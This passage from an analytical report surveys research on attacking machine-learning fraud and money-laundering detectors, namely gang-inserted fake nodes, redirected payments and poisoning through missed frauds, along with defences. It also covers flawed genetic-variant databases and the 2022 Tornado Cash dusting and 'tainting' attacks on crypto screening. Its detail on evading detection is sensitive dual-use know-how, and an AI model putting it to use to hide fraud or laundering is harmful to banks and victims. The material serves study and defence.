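Doctors would prescribe a planted drug for an obscure disease far less often than they prescribed ivermectin, so the total harm would probably be much smaller. But fewer sceptics would examine the evidence. Several groups re-examined the ivermectin trials within a year, and few drugs for rare diseases would get that much attention.

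### In diagnosis

A false claim can affect a patient's diagnosis without first being tested in a trial. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, affects about one person in 500 and can kill young athletes without warning. Laboratories look for its cause in the patient's genes and, as with other genetic diseases, rely partly on published claims about each variant.

Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, searched genetic data from 6,503 Americans for variants that a leading database listed as causes of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. They found 94, including five that were suspiciously common, each carried by at least 2.9% of black Americans. The disease affects only 0.2% of people, so even if every patient carried one of these variants, at most about one in 15 of its carriers could have the disease.

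They then searched the records of a genetic-testing laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients had received reports that classified one of two such variants as "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". Six more had reports that listed one of the two as uncertain or debated. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign. Ten of the 13 patients were of African ancestry, one was of Asian ancestry, and the other two had no ancestry recorded.

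The original papers had used small control groups. For one of the variants, researchers in France had looked for it in 100 people without the disease, who between them have 200 copies of the gene. Among white Americans, 0.0122% of copies carry the variant, and among black Americans 1.57% do. The chance of finding it at least once in 100 controls is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.000122)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2% if all the controls are white

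1 − (1 − 0.0157)²⁰⁰ ≈ 96% if all of them are black

A control group of European descent would thus almost certainly have included no carriers, and the variant would have seemed to occur only in patients. Manrai and colleagues calculate that a control group of 200 people, only 20 of them black, would have given a 50% chance of avoiding the mistake.

Nine of the 13 patients already had a clinical diagnosis, so their diagnosis did not depend on the gene test. The greater danger was to their relatives. Those who shared the harmless variant could face years of heart examinations and advice to give up sport. Those who lacked it could be told they were safe and stop their examinations, even though the true cause of the family's disease was still unknown. So one false positive can lead to several false negatives in the same family. Manrai and colleagues also warn that doctors may overestimate the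 benefit of an implanted defibrillator for a patient whose symptoms are unclear. They could not determine whether anyone had told the families about the correction.

A genetic label can also cost people money. *Exploring Health Care Disparities in Genetic Testing and Research for Hereditary Cardiomyopathy* cites a Dutch study in which people without symptoms had difficulty when they applied for insurance.

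Databases of variants have improved since then, but unevenly. In *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023) tested the two leading databases on the genomes of 2,504 adults who were healthy enough to volunteer. They counted how many of these adults, according to each database, should have had one of 48 metabolic disorders for which California screens newborns. Together the disorders affect about one baby in 3,200, so the correct count was probably zero.

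ClinVar, a free database to which laboratories submit their findings, implied eight cases in 2014 and one in 2020. HGMD, whose staff collect variants from published papers, implied 126 cases in 2014 and 157 in 2020, if we include its less certain entries. Of the 157 people, 94 were of African ancestry, a group that made up 26% of the sample. This imbalance was no longer statistically significant once Sharo and colleagues removed every variant that was common in any large population, as newer guidelines recommend. They did not measure false negatives, so the test can't show whether ClinVar also misses more disease-causing variants than HGMD does.

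Wrong entries can also lead to more wrong entries. Under the guidelines, a laboratory can count a known harmful variant as evidence that a new variant at the same position in a protein is harmful. Developers also train prediction programs on the databases, so a false entry becomes training data, much as a false triple in a graph does.

This weakens the DNA test as a check on a model such as SHEPHERD. Suppose a poisoned graph leads the model to suggest the wrong disease. If the patient carries a harmless variant that a database lists as a cause of that disease, the test will appear to confirm the suggestion.

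### Who bears the cost

People whose ancestry is missing from the data can be harmed by both kinds of error. They are more likely to carry a harmless variant that nobody has recognised as common, and less likely to get a clear answer when they are ill. G2 Intelligence's *Racial Disparities in Access Reduce Utility of Genetic Testing* describes a study of genetic tests for heart-muscle disease in which 39.8% of patients from under-represented minorities received an inconclusive result, compared with 24.6% of white patients. *Genomics of pediatric cardiomyopathy* reports that researchers have found fewer known disease-causing variants in people of African ancestry.

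Missed diagnoses can be fatal. *Disparities in the Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Obstructive Cardiomyopathy* cites figures on student athletes who died suddenly between 1985 and 2000. Of the deaths investigators attributed to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, 55% were of African Americans, who made up 8% of a database of nearly 2,000 patients with the disease. The comparison is rough, since student athletes and registered patients differ in more than race, but the gap is large enough to suggest that doctors fail to diagnose the disease in many black patients.

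Better data would not remove every inequality. *Family screening and genetic testing in transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis*, which covers another inherited heart disease, cites a survey in which black patients were less likely to receive treatment regardless of their genetic variant.

Patients with rare diseases are at risk for a different reason, because there is less evidence about their diseases and each false claim therefore has more influence, as it did for rare drugs in the Scorpius experiments. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in meta-analyses, where the odds that removing retracted trials would reverse the result were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more.

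These patients also have fewer alternatives. A doctor with nothing else to offer may reasonably try an unfamiliar drug from a list, while one whose patient has a good treatment is unlikely to switch. Trials of a planted drug also use up scarce participants. If a disease has 200 known patients and a trial needs 100, the trial occupies half of the people who could have tested a genuine candidate.

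## How have researchers deceived models that look for fraud and money laundering?

Criminals can influence much of what goes into a bank's records, though they can't edit the records themselves. They can open accounts or take over other people's, and choose where those accounts send money, how much and when, but they can't redirect payments from accounts they don't control.

Criminals have less control over the other numbers that a fraud model uses. A bank calculates many of these, such as the number of transfers to the same recipient in the past 30 days, from the customer's history. A criminal who wants that number to look ordinary has to make the transfers.

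Criminals can even influence the labels from which the model learns, because a fraud that the bank misses stays in its records as legitimate.

Researchers have simulated all these kinds of attack, but none of their experiments comes close to a full attack on a bank. The one with real bank transfers uses no graph model, and the one with a payment network uses synthetic data.

### Gangs that add fake nodes

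A gang can try to hide several frauds at once by surrounding them with fakes. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated this with a program called MonTi. It is an evasion attack because it adds nodes and links to the graph after the detector is trained. It is also a black-box attack, because the attacker sees the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, and plans the attack on a stand-in model.

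In one of their cases, the nodes are medical-insurance claims. Suppose a gang has filed five fraudulent claims and can file 19 more to protect them. MonTi selects up to 128 possible contacts from the claims within two links of the five. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then processes the five claims, the contacts and the 19 new claims together. Its output determines what each new claim contains and scores every link a new claim could have.

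Each new claim gets one link to one of the five. The remaining links go to the pairs with the highest scores, so one new claim may have 20 links and another only one. Most earlier programs added nodes one at a time and gave each the same number of links.

During its own training, MonTi tries to reduce a penalty for each fraudulent claim:

max(0, fraud score − benign score)

The penalty reaches zero once the stand-in model rates the claim as more likely benign than fraudulent. Hiding that claim any better would not lower the penalty further, so MonTi can focus on the others.

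Choi and colleagues used three real networks that contain fraud, none of them a network of bank payments. GossipCop-S has 16,488 news articles, linked if the same users tweeted them, and fake news counts as fraud. YelpChi has 45,900 reviews. LifeIns has 122,792 insurance claims from an unnamed company, 1,264 of them fraudulent.

The researchers attacked three GNNs designed to detect fraud. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select neighbours that resemble the node being classified, while GAGA sorts neighbours into groups, partly by their known labels. They always used a GCN, the standard GNN that Nettack easily fooled, as the stand-in. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector classified as benign before and after the attack.

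| Network | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| Reviews | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Insurance claims | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The attack was least effective on the insurance network, which is the closest of the three to finance. Choi and colleagues point out that insurance claims have discrete attributes, which leave an attacker fewer options than the continuous attributes in the other two networks. MonTi still raised the share of missed insurance frauds from 27.7% to 99.5% against an ordinary GCN, with another GCN as the stand-in. An insurer would have been much safer with a detector designed for fraud.

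The attack also required a lot from the gang, which could add an average of about 19 claims and 130 links to hide a group of three to six fraudulent claims. In practice, each extra claim would need a policyholder and probably a diagnosis. The success rate counts only the claims the gang set out to hide, so it doesn't show whether the detector would flag the extra ones. Experts at the company defined the links between claims, and the company didn't let the researchers describe them further, so outsiders can't judge whether a gang could create such links at will.

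Large gangs seemed to benefit more from the attack, but much of the difference may come from the number of fake articles they were given. Choi and colleagues measured a gang's size by counting its fraudulent nodes and their direct neighbours. On the news network, the attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48% to 59% for gangs with a count of ten or less, and from 55% to 99% for those above 1,000. The researchers gave the small gangs one fake article each and the largest at least 50.

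They also replaced parts of MonTi with random choices. Against GAGA on the news network, the full program raised the share of missed frauds from 21.7% to 43.7% in this test. The share still reached 39.3% with random links, but only 25.7% when the fake articles copied the attributes of randomly chosen real ones. The contents of the fake nodes therefore mattered much more than their links against GAGA, while the two mattered about equally against CARE-GNN. Effective contents may be hard to fake at a bank, because a launderer can't give a newly opened account a ten-year history.

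MonTi hardly changed the detectors' errors on nodes that it wasn't trying to hide. On the insurance claims, CARE-GNN misclassified 0.52% of the other nodes both before and after the attack, so an insurer that monitored only overall accuracy would see nothing unusual.

The other two of their five datasets, a network of Amazon products that people buy together and a citation network, are unrelated to fraud. The attacker could add one node with one link to mislead a GCN about one target. The share of misclassified targets rose from 20.3% to 96.4% for the products and from 24.3% to 85.3% for the papers. These results are better evidence about the weakness of an ordinary GCN than about fraud detection.

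### Redirected payments

A launderer may prefer to reroute existing payments rather than add fake accounts. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) simulated this for networks that allow many payments between the same two accounts. Such repetition is normal, and in the synthetic data they used, pairs of accounts with repeated payments in the same direction made over 91% of all payments.

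Earlier attack programs store a graph as a grid with one cell for each pair of accounts. If A pays B twice, both payments share a cell, so the program can't redirect only one of them. Heijmans and colleagues instead use a grid with a row for each account and a column for each payment. In each column, the sender has a −1, the recipient has a +1, and every other account has a 0.

To find the most damaging change, the program has to be able to redirect a payment gradually. Take the €900 that A paid to B in the five-account network at the start of this report. Suppose the program currently gives this payment a 40% chance of redirection, with C three times as likely as D to be the new recipient. The column for the payment then reads:

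| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

A's separate payment of €60 to B has its own column, which doesn't change. The program calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the detector's errors and shifts the probabilities accordingly, while keeping the expected number of redirected payments within the attacker's budget. Finally, it draws 50 sets of redirections from these probabilities and keeps the set that does the most harm.

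The search method is a version of PR-BCD, one of the attacks in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. It considers only some of the possible changes at a time to save memory, because a network of five million payments and half a million accounts has about 2.6 trillion possible redirections.

The main experiment used two synthetic networks from IBM. One has 515,088 accounts and 5,078,345 payments, of which 0.102% are illicit. The other is somewhat larger, and 0.051% of its payments are illicit. The detector, Multi-GIN, is a GNN that adds up messages from neighbouring accounts and classifies each payment as licit or illicit. The researchers trained it on earlier payments and attacked it on later ones, so this is evasion too.

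Heijmans and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the detector, the whole network and every illicit payment in it. The attacker can redirect only illicit payments, and only to criminal accounts, meaning accounts that send or receive at least one illicit payment at any time. The sender, amount and time of each payment stay the same.

When the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments, or about 800 of the 1,611 in the first network's test data, PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth, equivalent to a drop from 0.50 to 0.40. When the attacker redirected at most 5% of them, or about 80 on the first network, PR-AUC fell by less than 5% on both networks. Random redirection under the same rules did much less harm, so a launderer who shuffled payments among criminal accounts at random would gain little.

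The damage also depended heavily on the detector. Multi-PNA combines several operations, including the mean and the maximum, instead of relying on a sum. With half the illicit payments redirected, it lost about 3% of its PR-AUC on the first network and about 24% on the second. Random redirection lowered its PR-AUC by 2% and 4%, respectively. A bank therefore couldn't assume that a detector that resisted the attack on one set of payments would resist it on another.

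These rules are stricter than in most graph attacks, but they still give the attacker a lot of freedom. The attacker can use all 6,357 criminal accounts in the first network's test, as if every launderer belonged to one gang. The rules also don't require accounts to have the money they send. If A's €900 went to C instead of B, B would still pay E €880 on Wednesday, even if it didn't have the money.

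In a less restricted version of the attack, the attacker could redirect anyone's payments to any account. Redirecting 10% of all payments lowered PR-AUC by 39% to 70% across four IBM networks, and random redirection lowered it by 19% to 64%. But on the smallest network, redirecting 10% of the test payments means changing about 86,000, nearly all of them between innocent customers. Heijmans and colleagues themselves call this version implausible.

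### Training on attacked networks

Adversarial training is the defence that they tested. The idea is to attack the model repeatedly while it is still learning, and to train it on the results with the correct labels. In the notation used earlier for the attacker's problem, the defender looks for the parameters θ that

minimise max L( f(G′; θ) ), with the maximum over all graphs G′ that the attacker can make with at most k changes.

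The inner part represents the attacker, who picks the worst permitted graph for the current model, and the outer part represents the bank, which adjusts the model to reduce its errors on that graph. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so the training program uses the PR-BCD attack to find a bad graph, adjusts θ slightly, and repeats the process with the adjusted model. Because the model is trained on many disguises for the same kind of crime, it must rely on evidence that the disguises don't remove.

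Heijmans and colleagues first tried this in a separate pattern test on small synthetic networks with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The model had to identify which accounts belonged to each of 11 patterns, including scatter-gather and cycles of two to six payments. The attacker again had full knowledge but could redirect any payment, up to 10% of the total. The attack lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. After adversarial training, the average was about 88% under attack and still near 99% without one. Training against an attacker who could redirect 0.5% of payments provided most of the benefit.

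The scores for cycles of five and six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while the score for scatter-gather fell much less. This is probably because redirecting one payment breaks a long cycle, whereas a scatter-gather pattern contains several parallel routes.

This also makes the 80% hard to interpret, because the attack's definition compares the model's answers with the original labels. If a redirected payment breaks a cycle, the account may no longer belong to one, and a correct answer from the model may be counted as an error. This is less of a problem in the money-laundering experiment, because a payment between criminals remains illicit wherever it goes.

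A bank might try to detect such an attack by monitoring how many short cycles its network contains. Heijmans and colleagues therefore had the attacker keep the number of two- and three-payment cycles as close to the original as possible. This made the change in those counts much smaller, but the model scored less than one percentage point higher than it did under the attack without this restriction. Other statistics might still expose the attack.

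On the money-laundering data, they trained the finished detector further against an attacker who redirected 20% of the illicit payments, then attacked it again. Even with half of the illicit payments redirected, the detector lost only about as much performance as the original one had lost to random redirection. Its PR-AUC on data without manipulated payments changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

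That is a good result with little downside, but the training attack has to resemble the real one. On the first network, a detector trained against 10% redirection lost more at every level of attack than one trained against 20%, and its losses kept growing once the attacker redirected more than 10%. Training against the implausible attacker who can redirect anyone's payments lowered PR-AUC without an attack by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. On two of the four networks, that detector also did worse than the original against small attacks. The researchers always used PR-BCD for both training and testing, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a launderer who changed amounts or dates.

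### Missed frauds in the training data

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano studied what happens when a bank retrains its model on frauds the model missed. The attacker's frauds first evade the model, then poison it at the next retraining. The researchers tested the attack on six fraud detectors, none of which works on a graph. The detectors judge a transfer by its amount, its time and the customer's past dealings with the recipient.

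The researchers had two datasets of real transfers from an Italian bank, one from 2012–13 and one from 2014–15, but almost all the frauds in them were synthetic. The later dataset, which they used for the attacks, contains about 4,800 frauds, of which at most 627 are real.

In one simulation, a criminal has infected 30 customers' devices with malware and can watch their payments and send money from their accounts. For each customer, the criminal drafts a transfer that fits the customer's habits and tests it on a stand-in for the bank's fraud detector. If the stand-in flags the transfer, the criminal lowers the amount and tries again. Once the stand-in accepts it, the criminal submits it to the bank. If the bank's detector also accepts it, the theft succeeds and the transfer enters the bank's data as legitimate.

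The bank retrains its detector every one or two weeks, and after each round the criminal tries to take more. The boldest of three strategies raises the amount by 175% per round, with the increase capped at €5,000. If no other limits applied, a criminal who started with €400 would next try €1,100 and then €3,025. As soon as the detector catches one of these transfers, the bank freezes the customer's account.

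The next table covers two months of attacks on a bank that retrains every two weeks. Its ranges include all six detectors and all three strategies.

| What the criminal knows | Stolen from 30 customers | Customers whose accounts the bank froze |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customers' payments | €41,995 to €349,876 | 54% to 91% |
| Also the detector's input features and retraining schedule | €50,892 to €388,342 | 53% to 90% |
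| Everything | €213,026 to €1,029,231 | 0% |

Detectors often caught fraud too late. One detector, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), caught the boldest criminal in 91% of the accounts, but the criminal, who knew nothing about the system, still stole €65,107.

Even the criminal in the first row had better information than most real criminals have. The stand-in detector was trained on the 2012–13 dataset, which contains 588,211 transfers from the same bank. The same procedure generated the synthetic frauds in both datasets, so the stand-in and the bank's detector had learned similar patterns of fraud. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal would struggle to obtain such data, because banks don't publish it.

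It is also unclear how much of the money was due to poisoning, because the totals combine two effects of a missed fraud, both of which help the criminal. The missed fraud changes the detector at the next retraining, and it immediately changes the customer's history. For example, the recipient's account is no longer new to the customer, so a second transfer to it looks more normal even to a detector that hasn't changed.

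Two of the results suggest that the customer's history may matter more than retraining. First, the successful frauds in the first two rows of the table added very little poison, at most about 0.024% of all transfers. Second, if retraining were the main cause, a bank that retrained every week should usually have lost more than one that retrained every two weeks. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference, except when the criminal knew everything about a detector based on a neural network. In that case, weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses.

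The simulation also assumes that nobody but the detector notices the theft. The thefts totaled €349,876, so the average customer would have lost more than €11,000 in two months. Many would have complained, and the bank could then have corrected the labels before the next retraining. In money laundering, by contrast, the account owner is usually involved and has no reason to complain, so a missed payment could stay in the training data as "legitimate" for years. The experiment didn't cover laundering, but its basic mechanism probably fits laundering better than theft.

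The researchers' defence resembles adversarial training. Before each retraining, the bank copies real transfers, changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection, and labels the altered copies as fraud. It then adds the copies that the current detector misses to the training data. With the XGBoost detector, this almost completely stopped criminals with incomplete knowledge. But false alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. This increase is serious because the detectors already raised about four to eight false alarms for every fraud they caught.

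### A graph detector that edits its links

In *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, Wu, Liu and colleagues developed an early defence against poisoning for graph-based fraud detectors. They tested it on a network of 11,944 Amazon reviewers and a network of 13,643 real US Medicare claims, in which two claims are linked if they share a patient or healthcare provider within a certain period.

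Their attacker follows a few simple rules and doesn't need to know anything about the detector. In the Medicare network, the attacker randomly selects up to 25% of the fraudulent claims and changes figures that a fraudster could control, such as the reimbursement, to values typical of genuine claims. The attacker also replaces each claim's provider with that of a randomly chosen genuine claim, which gives the fraudulent claim new links. The attacker makes these changes before training but leaves the labels as they were, so the experiment doesn't cover frauds that the insurer has missed and labelled as genuine.

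The defence, GLSGNN, lets the detector adjust the strength of links while it learns. It starts with a method called singular value decomposition, which breaks the grid of links into a sum of simpler patterns. Some earlier defences keep only the strongest patterns, because random or false links often end up in the weak ones, but this also discards genuine detail. Wu and colleagues keep all the patterns and let training change them. The training program minimises

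L = L_out + α L_sparse + β L_class + γ L_diff

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The second grows with the number and strength of links, because fraudsters tend to add links. The third penalises links between fraudulent and genuine claims, and the fourth keeps the edited graph close to the original. The weights α, β and γ set the relative importance of the terms.

A link of strength 1 between a fraudulent claim and a genuine one adds 1 to L_class, while a link between two fraudulent claims adds nothing. Training can reduce this penalty by weakening the first link, unless that makes the classifications worse or moves the graph too far from the original.

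Wu and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent node gets a higher fraud score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5. With 25% of the fraudulent nodes altered, GLSGNN's AUC went from 0.730 to 0.733 on the Medicare claims and from 0.967 to 0.965 on the Amazon reviewers.

The experiment shows that GLSGNN detects fraud well on the Medicare claims, but the attack on them was too weak to show how much the defence protects it. GAT, an ordinary GNN with no special defence, also lost almost nothing on the claims (0.688 to 0.686), though it lost somewhat more on the Amazon network (0.916 to 0.883). GLSGNN's own score on the claims was highest, at 0.752, when the attacker had altered 15% of the frauds. An attack is unlikely to help a detector, so chance differences between the runs were probably larger than the effect of the attack.

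A bank would have other problems with this defence. About 38% of the Medicare claims in the test were fraudulent, compared with around 0.1% or less of the payments in IBM's networks. The method also stores grids with a row and a column for every node, so a single grid for IBM's network of 515,088 accounts would have about 265 billion entries.

Missed frauds could even cause the third penalty to make launderers harder to detect. Suppose a launderer's account is labelled "genuine" because nobody has caught its owner. The penalty then applies to its payments to known launderers but not to its payments to honest customers. Training would tend to weaken the links to known launderers, although they may be the best evidence against the account. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the formula.

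### What a bank gains by hiding its model

The experiments differ too much for anyone to rank the attacks by their results.

| Study | Type of attack | What the attacker knows | Data | Result without an added defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Evasion | The graph and some labels | Real insurance claims, reviews and news articles | Missed insurance frauds rise from about 16% to between 19% and 27% |
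| Heijmans and colleagues, laundering | Evasion | Everything | Synthetic payments | Multi-GIN's PR-AUC falls by up to a fifth |
| Heijmans and colleagues, patterns | Evasion | Everything | Small synthetic networks | PR-AUC falls from 99% to 80% |
| Paladini and colleagues | Evasion, then poisoning | From the victims' payments to everything | Real transfers with mostly synthetic frauds, no graph | €41,995 to €1,029,231 stolen |
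| Wu and colleagues | Poisoning | Typical values of genuine claims | Real insurance claims and reviewers | Small and uneven losses |

A bank gains little by hiding only the type of detector it uses. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, attackers could plan an attack on a GCN and still deceive quite different detectors. On the review network, this even worked better than planning on the same type of detector as the target. CARE-GNN missed 55.6% of the frauds when the attacker had used a GCN, and 31.9% when the attacker had used another CARE-GNN. On the insurance claims, using the same type worked better. In Paladini and colleagues' experiments, knowing the detector's input features and retraining schedule gave the criminal no consistent advantage.

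Hiding the exact parameters and the training data helps much more. When the criminal in Paladini and colleagues' study knew everything about the system, he stole roughly five to six times as much from the bank that used a random forest as when he knew nothing about it, and the bank never noticed.

A bank's best protection may be that outsiders can't see its customers' payments. The MonTi attack requires the whole graph and some of the labels, which is realistic for a review site but not for a bank. Launderers see only the payments into and out of their own gang's accounts. Xi and colleagues' attacks on a medical graph became much weaker when the attacker knew less than about a third of it, and few launderers would know that much of a bank's network. An employee could remove this protection by leaking the data.

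The fall of up to a fifth in Heijmans and colleagues' experiment therefore does not predict what launderers could do to a bank with a secret model. Random redirection is a better guide to what a launderer could achieve with no information. A launderer who has learned something from blocked payments or closed accounts would probably do better than that, but worse than the white-box attacker. For Multi-PNA on the second IBM network, with half of the illicit payments redirected, the fall would then be between 4% and 24%.

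Adversarial training doesn't depend on what the launderer knows. The bank has its own model and data, so it can run the white-box attack itself and train the model to resist it. But in that attack, it can redirect only the payments of launderers it has already caught. It would treat the others as honest customers, so the model would learn little about their methods.

Secrecy also does nothing to keep missed frauds out of the training data.

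## What manipulation of live transaction networks has been documented?

In the clearest documented case on a live network, somebody sent small payments in August 2022 that made innocent people look like customers of a service the US government had just sanctioned. Some trading sites locked out people who had received the payments. In most of the experiments on fraud detectors, by contrast, simulated criminals tried to make guilty accounts look innocent.

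The payments went through Ethereum, a public network for a cryptocurrency called ether. Its ledger lists every payment, so anyone can see the whole transaction network, whereas a bank would keep its own secret. The ledger identifies each account only by its address, a long string of characters, but many well-known people have made their addresses public. Recipients can't refuse payments, and nobody can cancel a payment once it is confirmed.

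### More than 600 unwanted payments

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that hides where money came from. A user pays a fixed amount of ether into a pool and later withdraws the same amount to another address. Many users deposit and withdraw identical amounts, so an observer can't tell whose deposit funded which withdrawal. The advocacy group Coin Center argues in its *Complaint* (2022), a lawsuit against the US government, that nobody controls the program and that honest people use it for private payments, such as donations to Ukraine.

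The US Treasury alleged that users had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over $455 million by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The $7 billion figure is probably too high, because Wang, Xiong and Knottenbelt, in *Blockchain Transaction Censorship*, give more than $7 billion as the total value of payments the service had processed, including legitimate ones.

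On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash's addresses, making it illegal for Americans to deal with them. A day later, someone was sending ether from Tornado Cash to celebrities and well-known cryptocurrency figures, according to The Block's *Crypto notables are being sent ETH from sanctioned Tornado Cash wallets*. The recipients included the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, the head of the exchange Coinbase. The sender was anonymous, but the payments looked like a protest, and one pseudonymous account had announced a plan to do this. By 13 August, the blockchain-security company PeckShield had counted more than 600 receiving addresses, some of them belonging to exchanges, BlockTempo reported.

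Reports disagree about how much each address received. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* gives 0.01 ether, or $19.25, but the correct figure is almost certainly 0.1 ether. PeckShield gave that figure, and so did Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, when he described the payment he received in a message quoted in ForkLog's *Aave blocks Justin Sun’s wallet amid Tornado Cash sanctions*. The design of Tornado Cash also supports it, because each pool handles one fixed amount and PeckShield traced the payments to the 0.1 ether pool. People in the industry call such payments "dust", but at Blockworks' exchange rate each one in this protest was worth about $190, and 600 of them about $115,000.

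Sun complained in his message that Aave, a lending site, had blocked his address because of the payment. Anthony Sassano, who writes a newsletter about Ethereum, reported the same. Uniswap and Balancer, two sites for exchanging cryptocurrencies, reportedly also blocked users. PeckShield counted the people who received money, not those who lost access to a site, so far fewer than 600 people may have been blocked.

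The blocks affected only the websites. In The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus*, the company says it blocked addresses only in its own web app. The programs that hold the loans run on Ethereum and stayed open to anyone who could reach them another way. Aave soon changed its website, and Sassano confirmed he had access again.

### How the screening rule led to the blocks

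Aave checked its visitors with data from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. TRM Labs describes three kinds of sanctions risk that a client can ask about:

- ownership risk, if the address is on a sanctions list or belongs to someone who is
- counterparty risk, if the address has dealt directly with a sanctioned one
- indirect risk, if money has passed between the two through several steps

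The data were correct that Sun's address had counterparty risk, because a sanctioned address had paid him. A site that blocked only for ownership risk would still have let him in. TRM Labs points out that staff at ordinary exchanges usually review an alert before anyone acts on it, whereas sites like Aave often run with little human intervention.

Aave at first attributed the errors to TRM Labs' data, but later clarified that its own website had caused them. TRM Labs says that its clients choose their own rules and that it can't block anyone. It adds that a policy of blocking every address with a sanctioned counterparty hadn't caused problems before. That is plausible, because anyone could send money from Tornado Cash's sanctioned addresses, whereas previously only the owner of a sanctioned address could send money from it.

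The case shows a flaw in link-based screening, not the poisoning of a trained model, because the screening used a fixed rule and the payments changed no model's parameters. It more closely resembles evasion, except that the sender wanted a false positive. The payments could have poisoned a fraud model later if a company had trained one on its list of blocked addresses. The training data would then have labelled well-known people as suspicious because of one payment they never requested.

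### Why the rule is hard to repair

When a launderer withdraws money from Tornado Cash, the ledger shows a payment from a sanctioned address to the launderer's own. The payment to Sun looked the same, and the ledger doesn't show who ordered either one. A site can't simply ignore such payments, because launderers get their money back through them.

TRM Labs lets clients ignore small sums. A site that ignored payments of 0.1 ether would have let in all the recipients, but a launderer could then withdraw 100 ether in 1,000 payments of 0.1, each to a different address. An attacker could also send each victim 1 ether, for about $1,900 per victim.

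Clients can also ignore dealings from before the sanctions. This protects people who used the service when it was legal, but not Sun, who received his payment afterwards. TRM Labs said it was developing data to help clients estimate whether a payment was unsolicited. The company would not dismiss suspected dust on its own, because doing so without clear guidance from regulators could put its clients at risk.

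The pattern of payments could help with such an estimate. Hundreds of famous people received the same sum within a few days, mostly at addresses they had long used, while someone who wants privacy would normally withdraw to a new address. But a launderer who knew that a site relied on these signs could withdraw to an old address and send dust to celebrities as cover.

Wang and colleagues studied the opposite error, users of Tornado Cash whom the sites failed to block. They found 2,282 addresses that had paid into or withdrawn from its ether pools between mid-September 2022 and early January 2023, while the sanctions were in force. Of these, 89 deposit addresses and 216 withdrawal addresses later dealt with Uniswap, Aave or dYdX, all of which said they screened users. One address withdrew from the 100-ether pool and, about three minutes later, exchanged 54.5 ether on Uniswap for 88,509 units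 of a currency tied to the dollar.

The researchers take these cases as evidence that the screening was inefficient, though some may not be screening errors. The ledger shows that an address used Uniswap's programs, but not whether its owner went through the screened website. A withdrawal address may also belong to someone who received dust, in which case letting that person in was correct.

Anyone could avoid the counterparty rule that caught Sun, who had done nothing, by making one extra transfer. In one example, a Tornado Cash user withdrew 49.8 ether to one address, moved part of it to a second address and part of that to a third, then exchanged 11.97 ether on Uniswap. The third address had no counterparty risk because it had never dealt with Tornado Cash directly.

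Tracing the money further would catch such transfers, but it would also flag more innocent people. If each of 600 recipients later paid 20 different people, a rule that looked two steps back would flag up to 12,000 more addresses. The exchanges on PeckShield's list would make this much worse, because an exchange may pay thousands of customers.

Attackers can also exploit the computing time that closer checks take. Ethermine was then the largest mining pool, one of the groups that added new transactions to Ethereum's ledger. From 10 to 24 August it added none that involved Tornado Cash, but it later let through 99 that reached the service through another program. To catch those, a computer has to run each transaction and check which addresses it contacts. Wang and colleagues wrote transactions that ran several slow programs before contacting Tornado Cash, so that a computer would spend a long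 time on each one before rejecting it. If every mining pool rejected them, the attacker would pay no fees, because none of the transactions would enter the ledger.

### A payment as a weapon

Dusting could also serve as a targeted attack, which Wang and colleagues call a tainting attack. The attacker deposits ether in a Tornado Cash pool, withdraws it to the victim's address, and waits for the screening sites to block the victim. The attacker spends the pool's fixed deposit amount on each victim.

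Being blocked by the website could cost a borrower much more than 0.1 ether. In an invented example, someone deposits 10 ether, worth $20,000, and borrows $15,000. If the debt exceeds 80% of the deposit's value, the lending program lets outsiders liquidate the loan by repaying some of the debt and taking part of the deposit at a discount. That limit is $16,000 at first, but if ether falls by 7%, the deposit is worth $18,600 and the limit drops to $14,880, below the debt. A borrower would normally add ether or repay some of the debt before that happened, but a blocked one may not manage it in time. The attacker can then liquidate the loan and profit from the discount.

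Wang and colleagues propose a faster version, in which the attacker moves the price with flash loans, but waiting for an ordinary fall in the price makes more sense. A flash loan lasts for a single transaction. If the price change were equally brief, even an unblocked borrower could not react to it, so the tainting would add nothing. A blocked borrower who knew how could still manage their own loan from a command line or through somebody else's website. The researchers described this attack but did not report anyone using it.

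### What the Treasury told the recipients

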